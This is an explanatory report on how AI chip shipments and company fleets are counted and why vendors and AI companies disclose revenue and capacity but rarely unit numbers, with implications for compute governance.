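# Why AI companies do not disclose chip shipments and fleets, and what this means for compute governance

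## What are chip shipments and fleets, and why would anyone count them?

Accelerators, or AI chips, are processors for the arithmetic of AI models. Nvidia, the largest vendor, sells data-center GPUs (graphics processing units, which were first used for computer graphics). Google and Amazon design their own accelerators, the TPU and Trainium. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers, first to train AI models on large amounts of data and then to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. A shipment is a chip that its vendor has delivered to a buyer, whether or not the buyer has switched it on. A fleet is all the accelerators that one company owns or rents at a given time.

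People count chips because computing power, or compute, largely determines who can build the most capable AI. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute behind notable AI systems had doubled about every six months for more than a decade, while the compute a dollar buys doubled only about every two years. Most of the growth therefore came from spending more money on more chips. An outsider who knew the size of a company's fleet would know a good deal about what the company could train and how much electricity it needed. Governments that restrict chip exports also have reason to count chips, so that they notice when some go missing.

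### From the designer to the AI lab

Nvidia designs the GPUs in its Blackwell generation, launched in 2024, but contracts out the manufacturing. Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2026) lists the main suppliers. Its foundries, the factories that make chips to its designs, are Samsung and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung supply the memory. Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble, test and package the final products. Each of these companies can count the chips, memory or finished products that it handles.

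The foundry prints circuits on a silicon disc called a wafer, which is then cut into pieces called dies. TSMC knows how many wafers it has processed for Nvidia, so it can estimate how many dies Nvidia has. The memory makers supply high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the dies and feed them data. Tirumala and Wong (2024), presenting Blackwell for Nvidia, listed eight sites for these stacks on each GPU. A memory maker could estimate the number of GPUs by dividing the number of stacks it has delivered by eight, but the result would cover only its own share of the total.

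At the packaging plant, a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate) joins dies and memory on a single base to make a package, the finished chip. This is the earliest point at which anyone can count whole accelerators. TSMC does about 90% of this kind of packaging, according to Akimitsu's study of concentration in the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

Server assemblers then mount the packages in servers and racks, and each can count the packages it installs. Depending on the deal, the company that buys a chip from Nvidia may not be the one that uses it, since Nvidia notes that some of its direct customers are server makers, system integrators and distributors. Nvidia has the most complete count of its own sales but probably knows less about where every chip ends up. The cloud company, which owns data centers and rents out computing, knows its own fleet but lacks the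 same knowledge of its rivals' fleets. Finally, the AI lab, which develops the models, knows what it has rented, but that may be an amount of computing rather than a list of chips.

Google handles most of this chain itself. It designs the TPU, owns the data centers and runs an AI lab, Google DeepMind. Epoch AI, a research organization that publishes estimates of chip sales and ownership, found that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its TPUs. When a chip goes from Google's suppliers to Google's own data centers, Google's accounts show no sale to an outside customer.

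### Made, shipped, installed, running, used

A statement that a company "has" a million chips could refer to any of several quantities.

| Quantity | What it counts | Who is best placed to know |
|---|---|---|
| Made | Finished packages that have passed testing | Designer and packaging plant |
| Shipped | Chips that the vendor has delivered to a buyer | Vendor |
| Installed | Chips in place and connected in a data center | Data-center owner |
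| Running | Installed chips that have power and are in service | Data-center owner |
| Used | Running chips that are doing work at a given moment | Data-center owner and the customer renting the chips |

Manufactured chips do not always ship. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to export the H20, a chip for the Chinese market. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for excess H20 inventory and purchase commitments, and later earned only about $60 million in H20 revenue under the licenses it received. Even when chips do ship, production and shipment can fall in different quarters, because a factory uses wafers and memory some time before the vendor sells the finished chip. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* accounts for this by assigning components to the quarter in which manufacturers used them.

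The gap between shipped and running chips matters more for public figures, because the best-known totals count shipments. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, aims to count chips that vendors have delivered and that are ready for installation. Some of those will still be waiting for a place in a data center. Epoch also does not subtract chips that their owners have retired. Both choices push the figure above the installed base, which is the number of accelerators in service worldwide, excluding chips that sit in a rack without running. Epoch argues that it can ignore retirements because shipments have grown so fast that chips from the last two years would make up a large majority of the stock even if none ever wore out. That seems right for now, but it would fail if growth slowed. It also does not address the delay before installation, a problem that is worst when shipments are growing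 quickly.

Even a running chip is not always in use. It can have power but be idle because no customer has work for it or because it is waiting for data from another chip. Only the operator's monitoring shows how often that happens.

### Owning and renting

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave. Most AI chips belong to the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies and operators of data centers. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

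Since a fleet can include rented chips, a GPU that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents belongs to both companies' fleets, and adding the two fleets together counts it twice. Some companies also both develop AI and rent chips to others. SpaceX, which now has an AI lab, rents part of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Google DeepMind shares its parent's chips with cloud customers and Google's other products. Outsiders do not know the split, so Epoch AI gives a wide range for DeepMind's use at the end of 2025, from about 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents. This unit expresses a chip's speed relative to Nvidia's H100.

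Epoch's central estimates for five leading labs (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI) total about 6.1 million H100-equivalents at that date. The world total was above 15 million, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The comparison is loose because the world total counts deliveries, but it fits Epoch AI's finding that most AI compute probably does not go to the frontier labs. Even a perfect list of the labs' fleets would miss more than half of the chips.

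### One rack in three units

Even when the chips are visible, the count depends on the unit. Nvidia sells the GB200 NVL72, a cabinet of Blackwell hardware, as a single system. By Nvidia's specifications, it holds 72 GPUs and 36 ordinary processors (CPUs). Each of those GPUs is a package of two dies joined to work as one, as Nvidia explains is the case for every Blackwell product, so the cabinet contains 144 dies. Nvidia's own wording blurs the distinction. The slides from Tirumala and Wong describe Blackwell as "two reticle-limited GPUs merged into one", using "GPU" for both the die and the package. (The reticle limit is the largest area that a chip-printing machine can expose at once.) A Blackwell shipment total that does not specify its unit could be off by a factor of two.

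Neither dies nor packages reveal how much computing the rack can do, and adding them to a pile of older chips would be like adding trucks to bicycles. H100-equivalents are meant to solve this. The H100 is the Nvidia GPU that was the most common AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI calculates the unit like this:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak 8-bit operations per second of the chip ÷ peak 8-bit operations per second of an H100)

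"8-bit" means that the chip uses eight binary digits for each number. Using fewer digits makes calculations faster but less precise. Epoch chose 8-bit because AI companies now widely use it.

Nvidia rates the whole rack at 720 petaflops at 8 bits, or 720,000 teraflops (a teraflop is a trillion operations per second). It rates one H100, in the faster of its two current versions, at 3,958 teraflops, so the rack is equivalent to about 182 H100s. The same rack can therefore be counted as 72 packages, 144 dies or 182 H100-equivalents, and each Blackwell package is equivalent to about two and a half H100s.

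Both of those speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some multiplications by zero. Without it, the H100's speed halves, according to a footnote in an Nvidia datasheet. Epoch's definition uses dense operations, which don't take the shortcut, but the ratio is the same as long as both chips are measured the same way. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tests AI hardware, lists 5,000 dense teraflops for each GB200 chip, and 72 times 5,000 divided by the H100's dense 1,979 is again 182. Dividing the rack's sparse figure by the H100's dense one would wrongly give 364.

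The unit is also based only on a chip's specified speed. Measured by memory, the rack is worth about 168 H100s, which is close to the speed-based figure. But Nvidia projects that 456 of these racks would train a large model four times as fast as 4,096 eight-GPU H100 systems. Each cluster has about 32,800 GPUs, so the projection implies that a Blackwell GPU trains as fast as four H100s, compared with two and a half according to the specifications. Buyers should discount this figure because it is a vendor's projection, not a measurement. Still, Epoch AI itself calls H100-equivalents an imperfect proxy, and a gap this large suggests that the third digit of any total is not meaningful.

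### Why hardware became something to govern

Compute governance is the use of computing hardware as a point at which to observe or regulate AI development. The argument for it in its usual form comes from Sastry and colleagues, who present it as one tool among several, next to safety tests of models and rules about training data. AI development needs data, algorithms and compute, and it needs skilled people. Of these, they argue, compute is the easiest to govern, because it is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a very concentrated supply chain. (Whether the amount of compute is a good guide to the danger of a model is a separate dispute.)

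Large collections of chips are hard to hide. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues gave the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding the building does not reveal what is running in it. The second limit seems more serious, since most data centers do other work too.

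Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. A cloud company can cut off a customer, and a chip running one job cannot run another at the same time. Data and algorithms are harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make more. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption algorithm.

The supply chain has remained concentrated since 2024. Akimitsu measures this with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of firms' squared market shares, scaled so that a monopoly scores 10,000. US competition agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Advanced packaging, where TSMC has a 90% share, scores 8,100. High-bandwidth memory, which three firms share, scores 4,174. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet light, so that step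 scores 10,000. For the accelerators themselves, Akimitsu has only an analyst estimate, which gives one firm about 86% of the market. Cloud computing scores 1,410. This pattern suggests counting chips upstream, because a single packaging company handles most of the world's accelerators before they go to many different owners. The concentration may not last. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that export controls could push China to build its own supply chain.

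Finally, chips are quantifiable. They are physical objects with published specifications, so they are easier to add up than the talent of a research team. Sastry and colleagues write that computing power can be "easily measured, reported, and verified". Measuring is easy for a company that has the chips in its own factory, ledger or data center. But reporting requires that company to hand over the number, voluntarily or under a legal duty, and verification requires someone else to be able to check it.

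## What do chip vendors and AI companies disclose, and what do they leave out?

Companies in the AI chip business publish a lot about their finances but little about chip quantities. Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter but has only occasionally disclosed how many chips it shipped in total. Google doesn't disclose how many TPUs it has made or uses. Several other companies have each given a single figure for one product. Epoch AI's estimates start from such disclosures, and it considers Nvidia's the most informative.

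### Nvidia

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier. Data centers accounted for $107.6 billion of it. According to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), $60.1 billion of the data center revenue came from a category called Hyperscale and $47.5 billion from one called ACIE.

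In May 2026, Nvidia began dividing its data-center revenue by customer instead of by product. It had previously split the revenue into compute (mainly GPUs and the servers around them) and networking (the switches and cables that connect them). Nvidia (2026) defines its new hyperscale category as the public clouds and the largest consumer internet companies. The other category, ACIE (AI clouds, industrial and enterprise), covers purpose-built AI data centers across other industries and countries.

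The new split gives more detail on who buys, with about 56% of data-center revenue in the October quarter coming from Hyperscale customers, but it makes chips harder to count. Analysts usually estimate Nvidia's shipments by dividing compute revenue by an average selling price (revenue from a product divided by the number of units sold). In May Nvidia still gave figures under the old split, $60.4 billion for compute and $14.8 billion for networking. The growth rates in the same announcement imply that compute fell from about 87% to 80% of data-center revenue in a year. An analyst who had only the total and assumed the previous year's share would have overstated compute revenue, and therefore the number of GPUs, by about 9%. This error is tolerable for now because prices are at least as uncertain. Epoch AI's range for the price of one Blackwell GPU in a GB200 system is $33,000 to $42,000.

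Compute revenue has never measured GPU sales alone, because it also includes CPUs, some connecting hardware, rented cloud computing and software, according to Epoch AI. Nvidia also does not consistently report revenue by chip model. It gives only hints in its commentary on the results, such as that Blackwell made up "nearly 70%" of data-center compute revenue in one quarter of 2025.

Nvidia's then chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave the best direct count in late 2025. He said that through October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 4 million GPUs of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 6 million of the Blackwell generation, excluding China in both cases. He counted each Blackwell die as a GPU, and each package has two dies, so the 6 million are 3 million packages. Huang also put Hopper revenue at $100 billion, an average of $25,000 per GPU. Calculating an average selling price this way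 requires both units and revenue for the same set of chips, and vendors rarely disclose both.

The totals are still rough. If Huang rounded to the nearest million, Nvidia had shipped between 3.5 and 4.5 million Hopper GPUs and between 2.75 and 3.25 million Blackwell packages. The totals also exclude China. Epoch AI cites a Reuters report in which analysts estimated that Nvidia shipped about 1 million of its China-market H20s in 2024 alone, equal to about a seventh of the 7 million GPUs in Huang's two totals. Huang also did not break the totals down by quarter or buyer.

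Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that Huang has since stepped down. Nvidia's November announcement again leads with revenue. Its main news about Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, is that the 72-GPU rack "has shipped". It gives no quantity there, though secwatch.observer lists CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and the cloud company Nebius among the recipients.

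The November filing also shows that Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion. The increase suggests that Nvidia expects to build many more chips, but the commitments could cover memory, wafers or assembly, for any chip generation. The filing's forecast for the next quarter assumes no data-center compute revenue from China. If that assumption holds, the share of chips missing from a total that excludes China will shrink.

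### The other chip designers

Epoch AI estimates that Google holds the most AI compute, so its lack of disclosure matters most. The closest public figures come from Broadcom, which handles the physical design of Google's TPUs and places the manufacturing orders. Broadcom reports its AI semiconductor revenue each quarter, which totaled $12.2 billion in its 2024 fiscal year, and its executives have said that custom accelerators make up roughly 65% to 70% of that revenue. But Broadcom also makes accelerators for other customers and doesn't publish Google's share. To estimate TPU shipments from these figures, an outsider has to guess Google's share, the price of each TPU, and the mix of several TPU generations whose prices differ by a factor of about five.

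Amazon was more open on one occasion. With its results of February 5, 2026, it stated that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed", and on the accompanying call it said "over" 1.4 million. Epoch AI points out that "landed" could mean delivered or already running. If it means running, the number delivered would be higher, because some chips may not have been switched on yet. The count also seems to describe early February instead of the end of the quarter, so it would be too high for December because it includes about five more weeks of chips. Epoch thinks these uncertainties might add error bars of about 10%, and it now mostly relies on Amazon's figure instead of its own earlier estimate.

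The statement covered only one generation, Trainium2. Amazon described the newer Trainium3 as "seeing strong demand" but gave no volume, and the 1.4 million also excludes its older Trainium1 and Inferentia chips. Estimates for those older chips in 2024 range from about 200,000 to 1 million, but each is only about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so even the high figure would add a modest amount of computing power. Amazon had also confirmed that one site, in New Carlisle, Indiana, had "nearly" 500,000 Trainium2 chips by October 2025.

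AMD, which competes with Nvidia in GPUs, reports one revenue figure for its data-center division. The division sells both Instinct GPUs and EPYC server CPUs, and AMD doesn't regularly report their revenue separately. It has said that Instinct revenue exceeded $5 billion in 2024 and that revenue from one Instinct series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI had to assume that GPUs made up between 25% and 40% of the division's revenue. Estimates of AMD's GPU shipments therefore depend on uncertain revenue as well as uncertain prices.

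Intel was at first the most open chip vendor. In late 2024 it set a target of selling 200,000 to 250,000 Gaudi 3 accelerators in 2025. It then seems to have stopped reporting Gaudi revenue separately, and in mid-2025 it wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory. Epoch doubts that Intel met the target.

Meta and Microsoft design accelerators for their own use. Meta disclosed in March 2026 that it had deployed "hundreds of thousands" of its MTIA chips, which could mean 200,000 or 900,000. Epoch AI believes most are older models with a small fraction of an H100's speed. Microsoft has deployed some of its Maia chips, but there is little public information on how many.

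The two Chinese vendors that Epoch tracks disclose very different amounts. Epoch takes its numbers for Huawei, the country's leading designer of accelerators, from outside analysts and press reports. For 2025 these range from 200,000 chips, according to the US Commerce Department, to about 800,000, according to SemiAnalysis, though the lower figure may cover only chips made entirely within China. Cambricon, a smaller Beijing company, stated in its 2025 annual report that it produced 127,673 units and sold 117,436.

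Those numbers also need adjusting, because they cover all of Cambricon's products, including small, cheap chips for devices outside data centers. The report also gives revenue by segment and growth rates for production and sales, from which Epoch calculates that Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024. Epoch attributes about 25,000 of them to the company's main data-center accelerator, the Siyuan 590, and the remaining 13,900 to the small chips, which implies a price of about 471 yuan per small chip. At that price, the small-chip revenue for 2025 implies about 7,200 units, which leaves roughly 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Small chips make up only 6% of the 2025 total, so even a large error in the assumptions about them would barely change the accelerator count.

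### Companies that run the chips

Some of Nvidia's customers have published their own GPU counts, usually as minimums. CoreWeave wrote in its March 2025 prospectus that it was running more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, on more than 360 megawatts of power. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that Meta would end the year with more than 1.3 million GPUs. In July 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said he expected to have "well over 1 million GPUs brought online" by the end of that year. The last two figures were forecasts, and Altman's could mean either OpenAI's whole fleet or only the GPUs added that year.

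The newest and most detailed disclosures come from prospectuses, which companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission on Form S-1 when they want to sell shares to the American public. SpaceX's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated May 20, 2026, discloses that Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity at two data-center complexes, Colossus and Colossus II (quoted in Willison, 2026). Either side can end the agreement on 90 days' notice. The newsletter robonomics, in *SpaceX*, quotes a SpaceX filing that says the capacity includes "approximately 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs", and takes the customer to be Anthropic.

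The contract's GPU count and price work out to a rent of about $46,000 per GPU per year, or $5.27 an hour. The computing power is harder to calculate because the quoted line does not specify the GPU models. The 325,000 GPUs would amount to 325,000 H100-equivalents if they were all H100s, or about 820,000 if they were all GB200-type Blackwell GPUs. robonomics assumes a mixture, with 150,000 H100s at Colossus. Even so, the line gives the public a count of part of Anthropic's fleet from the company that owns the chips.

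SpaceX reports its own total capacity in units of power. Its prospectus put deployed compute at 1.0 gigawatt but, as theinnovationattorney observes, gave no utilization rate (the share of capacity in use). By September 30 the figure was 1.7 gigawatts of "nameplate" capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026). Nameplate capacity is the power the equipment is rated for, which may differ from the power the chips are drawing.

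Power capacity gives only a rough estimate of the number of chips. robonomics estimates that Anthropic's 325,000 GPUs need about 590 megawatts, or 1.8 kilowatts each, including cooling and other equipment. At that rate, 1.7 gigawatts would support about 940,000 GPUs. At the roughly 1.4 kilowatts per GPU implied by CoreWeave's minimums, it would support nearly 1.2 million. Neither number is a good estimate of SpaceX's fleet, since newer chips draw more power and some of the capacity may be unused.

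### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's prospectus, filed on October 26, 2026, names the four families of chips that run its models: Trainium, TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD. It gives the company's commitments to future computing in dollars. At the end of June, Anthropic had fixed or minimum purchase commitments of about $265.6 billion, up from $54.6 billion six months earlier (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*). It had also signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. New or amended agreements after June added about $245 billion of minimum obligations.

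Nobody can simply add these sums, because the measures overlap. In the October version Anthropic even left its own total blank, as "more than $[ ]", to be filled in later. Commentators have therefore arrived at quite different totals:

- Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, gives $542 billion to $567 billion, including an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028 to 2031 that Anthropic keeps out of its table of commitments.
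- Parekh (2026), in *AI*, working from reports of an earlier draft, gives up to $750 billion.
- Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts it at roughly $800 billion.

The minimum payments to the three large clouds are firmer. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports $121.3 billion for Google, $110.0 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft, based on an amended version of the prospectus. Anthropic owes the money whether or not it uses the capacity. These figures tell the public far more about who supplies Anthropic than it knew a year ago, but they don't reveal the size of Anthropic's fleet. The payments extend over years, for chips whose future prices are unknown, and some of Anthropic's other commitments pay for buildings and power.

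Some companies may not yet have a number of chips to disclose. Anthropic says its strategy is "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments." It leases buildings before choosing the chips, and a building leased today could hold any of the four chip families. If a regulator had asked in October how many accelerators Anthropic would have in 2029, the company might have truthfully answered that it didn't know.

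Anthropic disclosed more about how it uses its compute than about its hardware. Its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of that went to research and development and that Anthropic estimated less than a third went to serving customers, a breakdown that a chip count alone could not have provided.

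Besides spending figures, public descriptions of Anthropic's deals often give capacity in gigawatts. The investment site inter.capital lists up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon and about 3.5 gigawatts of TPUs through Broadcom from 2027 to 2031. The Amazon figure is a maximum, whereas the prospectus gives minimum payments.

### Cumulative, rounded and occasional

The statements that do give a number of chips have a good deal in common, but not everything.

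| Company | Number stated | What it covers | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4 million Hopper GPUs, 6 million Blackwell dies | All shipments through October 2025, without China | Buyers, quarters, models within each generation |
| Amazon | 1.4 million Trainium2 | All chips "landed" by about February 2026 | Delivered or running; other generations |
| Meta, own chips | "Hundreds of thousands" of MTIA | All deployed by March 2026 | The number to within a factor of several; generations |
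| Meta, GPUs | More than 1.3 million | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Models; whether it happened |
| CoreWeave | More than 250,000 GPUs | Fleet at the end of 2024 | Models |
| SpaceX | About 325,000 Nvidia GPUs | Capacity for one customer, 2026 | Models; the rest of the fleet |
| Cambricon | 117,436 units | Sales in 2025 | Accelerators versus smaller chips |

The vendors' counts are mostly running totals, with Cambricon as the exception. A running total is fine for estimating how many chips exist, but calculating shipments for a particular period requires subtracting one total from another of the same kind. If Nvidia published new Hopper and Blackwell totals next year, again rounded to the nearest million, the difference between the old and new figures could be wrong by as much as a million for each generation. Nvidia reports revenue much more precisely, giving $81,615 million for the quarter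 to April 2026.

Companies also tend to choose when to disclose chip numbers. They report revenue on a fixed schedule, but Huang's totals and Amazon's 1.4 million came when each company decided to give them. Amazon gave its figure along with the news that customers had taken all the Trainium2 capacity, while Intel published a unit target but apparently no unit result. This handful of cases suggests that companies prefer to give unit figures when the news is good. They sometimes disclose numbers when the news is bad, too. When US export controls stopped sales to China in 2025, AMD disclosed an $800 million charge for a single chip model, the MI308, and Nvidia disclosed a charge for the H20, but both charges were in dollars rather than units.

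Companies that rent computing or sell it by contract show the clearest preference for reporting dollars and gigawatts. The preference is weaker among owners of large GPU fleets, since Meta and CoreWeave have both given GPU counts. Even Nvidia describes its future sales mainly in money. In late 2025 it told investors that it could foresee a rounded, cumulative $0.5 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin revenue through the end of 2026, as Converge Digest reported.

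Cambricon shows that a chip company can publish exact annual unit sales, but it is a very small part of the market. By Epoch AI's conversion, Cambricon's roughly 110,000 accelerators equal about 29,000 H100s, less than 0.3% of the more than 10 million H100-equivalents that the vendors Epoch tracks sold in 2025.

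## Why do chip vendors keep unit sales to themselves?

Chip vendors keep unit sales to themselves partly because nobody makes them publish the numbers. Neither accounting standards nor the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) require vendors listed on a US exchange to report how many chips they sell. Vendors also have reasons to disclose less than they could, but few have explained them, so outsiders have to infer most of these reasons from what the vendors publish and when.

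### What US rules require

The accounting standard ASC 280 (reprinted with commentary in EY, 2026) requires a public company to report revenue and profit for each of its segments, the parts of the business that its top managers assess separately. Once a year, the company must also report revenue by country and by product or group of similar products. If one customer accounts for 10% or more of revenue, the company must disclose the amount but can leave out the name.

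The SEC's rules come closest to requiring vendors to disclose unit sales. Item 303 of Regulation S-K (*Subpart 229.300*) requires managers to explain material changes in revenue, including how much comes from prices, volume or new products. The SEC's *Financial Reporting Manual* also calls for a discussion of the "price vs. volume mix" when sales rise materially. Nvidia's filing for the quarter to April 26, 2026 shows how these rules work in practice.

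| Subject | What Nvidia reported |
|---|---|
| Segments | Compute & Networking: $74.6 billion of revenue. Graphics: $7.1 billion |
| Customers above 10% | Three direct customers with 21%, 17% and 16% of revenue, all unnamed |
| Countries | US $63.8 billion, Taiwan $12.0 billion, China $4.6 billion, others $1.3 billion |
| Cause of the growth in Compute & Networking | "The ramp of our Blackwell systems" and demand for networking products |
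| Number of chips | Nothing |

Nvidia reports customer and country figures every quarter, although ASC 280 requires them only once a year. But the standard gives companies a lot of discretion. EY notes that it does not define "similar" products, so Nvidia's larger segment can include both GPUs and network switches. Companies can also choose how to assign sales to countries. Nvidia uses the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the chips may have gone somewhere else, so the country figures are little help to anyone looking for diversion (chips going to users or countries for which their export was not authorized).

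Nvidia does not divide its growth between price and volume. Because Item 303 lists new products as a third possible cause of growth, Nvidia can argue that naming Blackwell is enough. Even if Nvidia had reported that prices rose 20% and volume rose 50%, which would account for an 80% rise in revenue, readers still would not have known how many chips it sold. But if it also published its unit sales for one quarter, readers could use the growth rates to calculate sales for every other quarter.

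Nvidia's next annual report may show how much discretion chip vendors have over what they disclose. Nvidia's *Segment Information* for the year to January 2026 still split data-center revenue into $162.4 billion from compute and $31.4 billion from networking. Nvidia has since replaced that split with one by type of customer. EY interprets the accounting rules as requiring a company that manages itself by type of customer to still report revenue by product once a year. Nvidia will therefore need to group its annual revenue by product in some way, though it may argue that its two segments already do this.

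Lawmakers can use securities law to make companies report physical quantities. The same subpart makes oil and gas producers follow an accounting standard that requires them to report their reserves in barrels and cubic feet, a requirement that goes back to energy laws of the 1970s. A figure missing from a public filing may still have reached the SEC. Apple (2024) answered questions from SEC staff in a letter whose public version has asterisks in place of some information. Apple gave the agency the missing parts separately, under a procedure called Rule 83.

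### What a unit count gives away

The most likely motive for secrecy is to keep average prices private. Huang's Hopper totals work out to $25,000 per GPU, a kind of figure buyers cannot normally look up. Epoch AI thinks the DGX A100, a server launched at $199,000 in 2020, may have been Nvidia's last flagship AI product with a list price. Large buyers now negotiate, and each could compare its own price with an official average.

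Apple, for example, paid $3.7 million to $4 million for each GB300 rack, the successor to the GB200, according to a report cited by Epoch AI. HSBC analysts estimated that these racks sell for about $3 million. If Apple could have confirmed that figure from Nvidia's accounts, it would have known that it was paying roughly a quarter to a third more than average, and would presumably have asked for a discount.

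Suppliers and rivals could also use unit sales figures. Epoch AI estimates that a B200, the standard Blackwell GPU, costs about $6,400 to produce, and Huang said in 2024 that it would sell for $30,000 to $40,000. That implies a gross margin (the share of the price left after production costs) of 79% to 84%, compared with the roughly 75% Nvidia reports for the whole company. A memory maker that knew the margin on the product containing its memory would have a better case for raising its own price. A rival such as AMD would learn how far it had to undercut Nvidia to win an order.

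A quarterly count would reveal more than Huang's total did, because it would show how prices changed. Epoch AI's central estimates for the H100 and H200 fall from about $30,700 in 2023 to $25,600 in 2025. If buyers had seen that decline in official figures, they might have delayed their orders or bargained harder. Huang's figures give one average price for the whole period, and he released them when Blackwell already made up most of Nvidia's sales. He also probably rounded the unit total, so the true average could be anywhere from about $22,000 to $29,000, even if his $100 billion revenue figure was exact.

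No vendor appears to have given price as its reason for withholding unit sales. This motive is therefore an inference, but it fits what Nvidia has chosen to release.

The secrecy looks rather pointless, however, because rivals can already buy useful but rough price estimates from analysts. HSBC puts the price of a GB200 rack at $2.6 million, while SemiAnalysis puts it at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, up to 35% more. For the H100, CNBC reported a range of $25,000 to $40,000 in March 2024, and six months later the *Financial Times* quoted SemiAnalysis's figure of $20,000 to $23,000. In 2024 SemiAnalysis also listed the same $24,000 price for the H100 and the H200, although Epoch AI estimates that the H200's extra memory alone adds about $1,000 to its cost.

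Estimates like these are probably good enough for a rival, especially since AMD and Nvidia share some customers and can learn from them what the other is offering. Buyers would gain more from an official number, because Nvidia's sales staff can dismiss an analyst's estimate during a negotiation but cannot easily dismiss Nvidia's own accounts. So if price is the motive, the secrecy probably protects Nvidia more from its customers than from its competitors.

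### Apple stops counting iPhones

Apple is a useful comparison because it used to publish unit sales and then stopped. *Apple Will Stop Disclosing How Many iPhones, iPads, and Macs It Sells* (Kelleher, 2018) reports that Apple's finance chief, Luca Maestri, announced the change on November 1, 2018. Maestri said that the units sold in a 90-day period were "not necessarily representative of the underlying strength of our business". According to a transcript on iClarified, he added that units had become less relevant because Apple sold a broader range of products at a wider range of prices. Tim Cook, the chief executive, compared unit sales to the number of items in a shopping cart, which is a poor guide to their total value.

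Others suspected a reason that Apple had not stated. In the quarter Apple had just reported, iPhone unit sales were flat at 46.9 million while iPhone revenue rose 29%, so all the growth came from higher average prices. MacRumors' *Apple to Stop Providing Unit Sales Data for iPhone, iPad and Mac* (2018) suggested that this might be why Apple wanted to stop reporting unit sales. "Companies typically stop reporting metrics when the metrics are about to turn," the analyst Walter Piecyk said in The Express Tribune. Two months later, Apple cut its revenue forecast for the new quarter from at least $89 billion to about $84 billion, mostly because of weak iPhone sales in China. Piecyk seems to have been right, though Apple's stated reasons could also have been sincere.

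Maestri's point about prices applies to chips too. Epoch AI puts the price of Nvidia's China-market H20 at $10,000 to $13,000 in 2025 and the price of a GPU in a GB300 system at $38,000 to $49,000. A total that combined the two would be a poor guide to Nvidia's finances. But Nvidia could avoid this problem by publishing a count for each model, as Apple could have done with its phones. Nvidia gave a similarly general reason for changing its revenue categories in May 2026, saying that the new ones better reflect its "current and future growth drivers". It gave that reason for a change in revenue reporting, not for withholding unit sales.

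A chip vendor also has more to lose than Apple did. iPhone prices were public, so the average selling price mainly showed which models people were choosing. With AI chips, the average reveals the outcome of private negotiations.

### Why silence can last

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that a seller can be expected to reveal what it knows, because buyers or investors will take silence as bad news. They assumed that everyone knows the company has the information, that the company cannot lie about it and that publishing it is free.

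Suppose companies are worth anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and each company knows its own value. If they all stay silent, investors value each one at the average, 0.5. Companies worth more than 0.5 then gain by publishing. Investors now know that the silent companies are worth between 0 and 0.5 and value them at 0.25, so those worth more than 0.25 publish as well. This continues until only the worst company has no reason to publish.

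Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that the process stops early if publishing has a cost, such as the advantage it gives to competitors. Call the cost c, and suppose that every company worth less than some threshold t stays silent. Investors value the silent companies at their average, t/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

If companies' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and publishing costs 0.2, the 40% of companies worth less than 0.4 stay silent, and investors value each at 0.2. A company worth 0.35 is then undervalued, but publishing would leave it with only 0.15. Investors therefore cannot conclude that a silent company is among the very worst.

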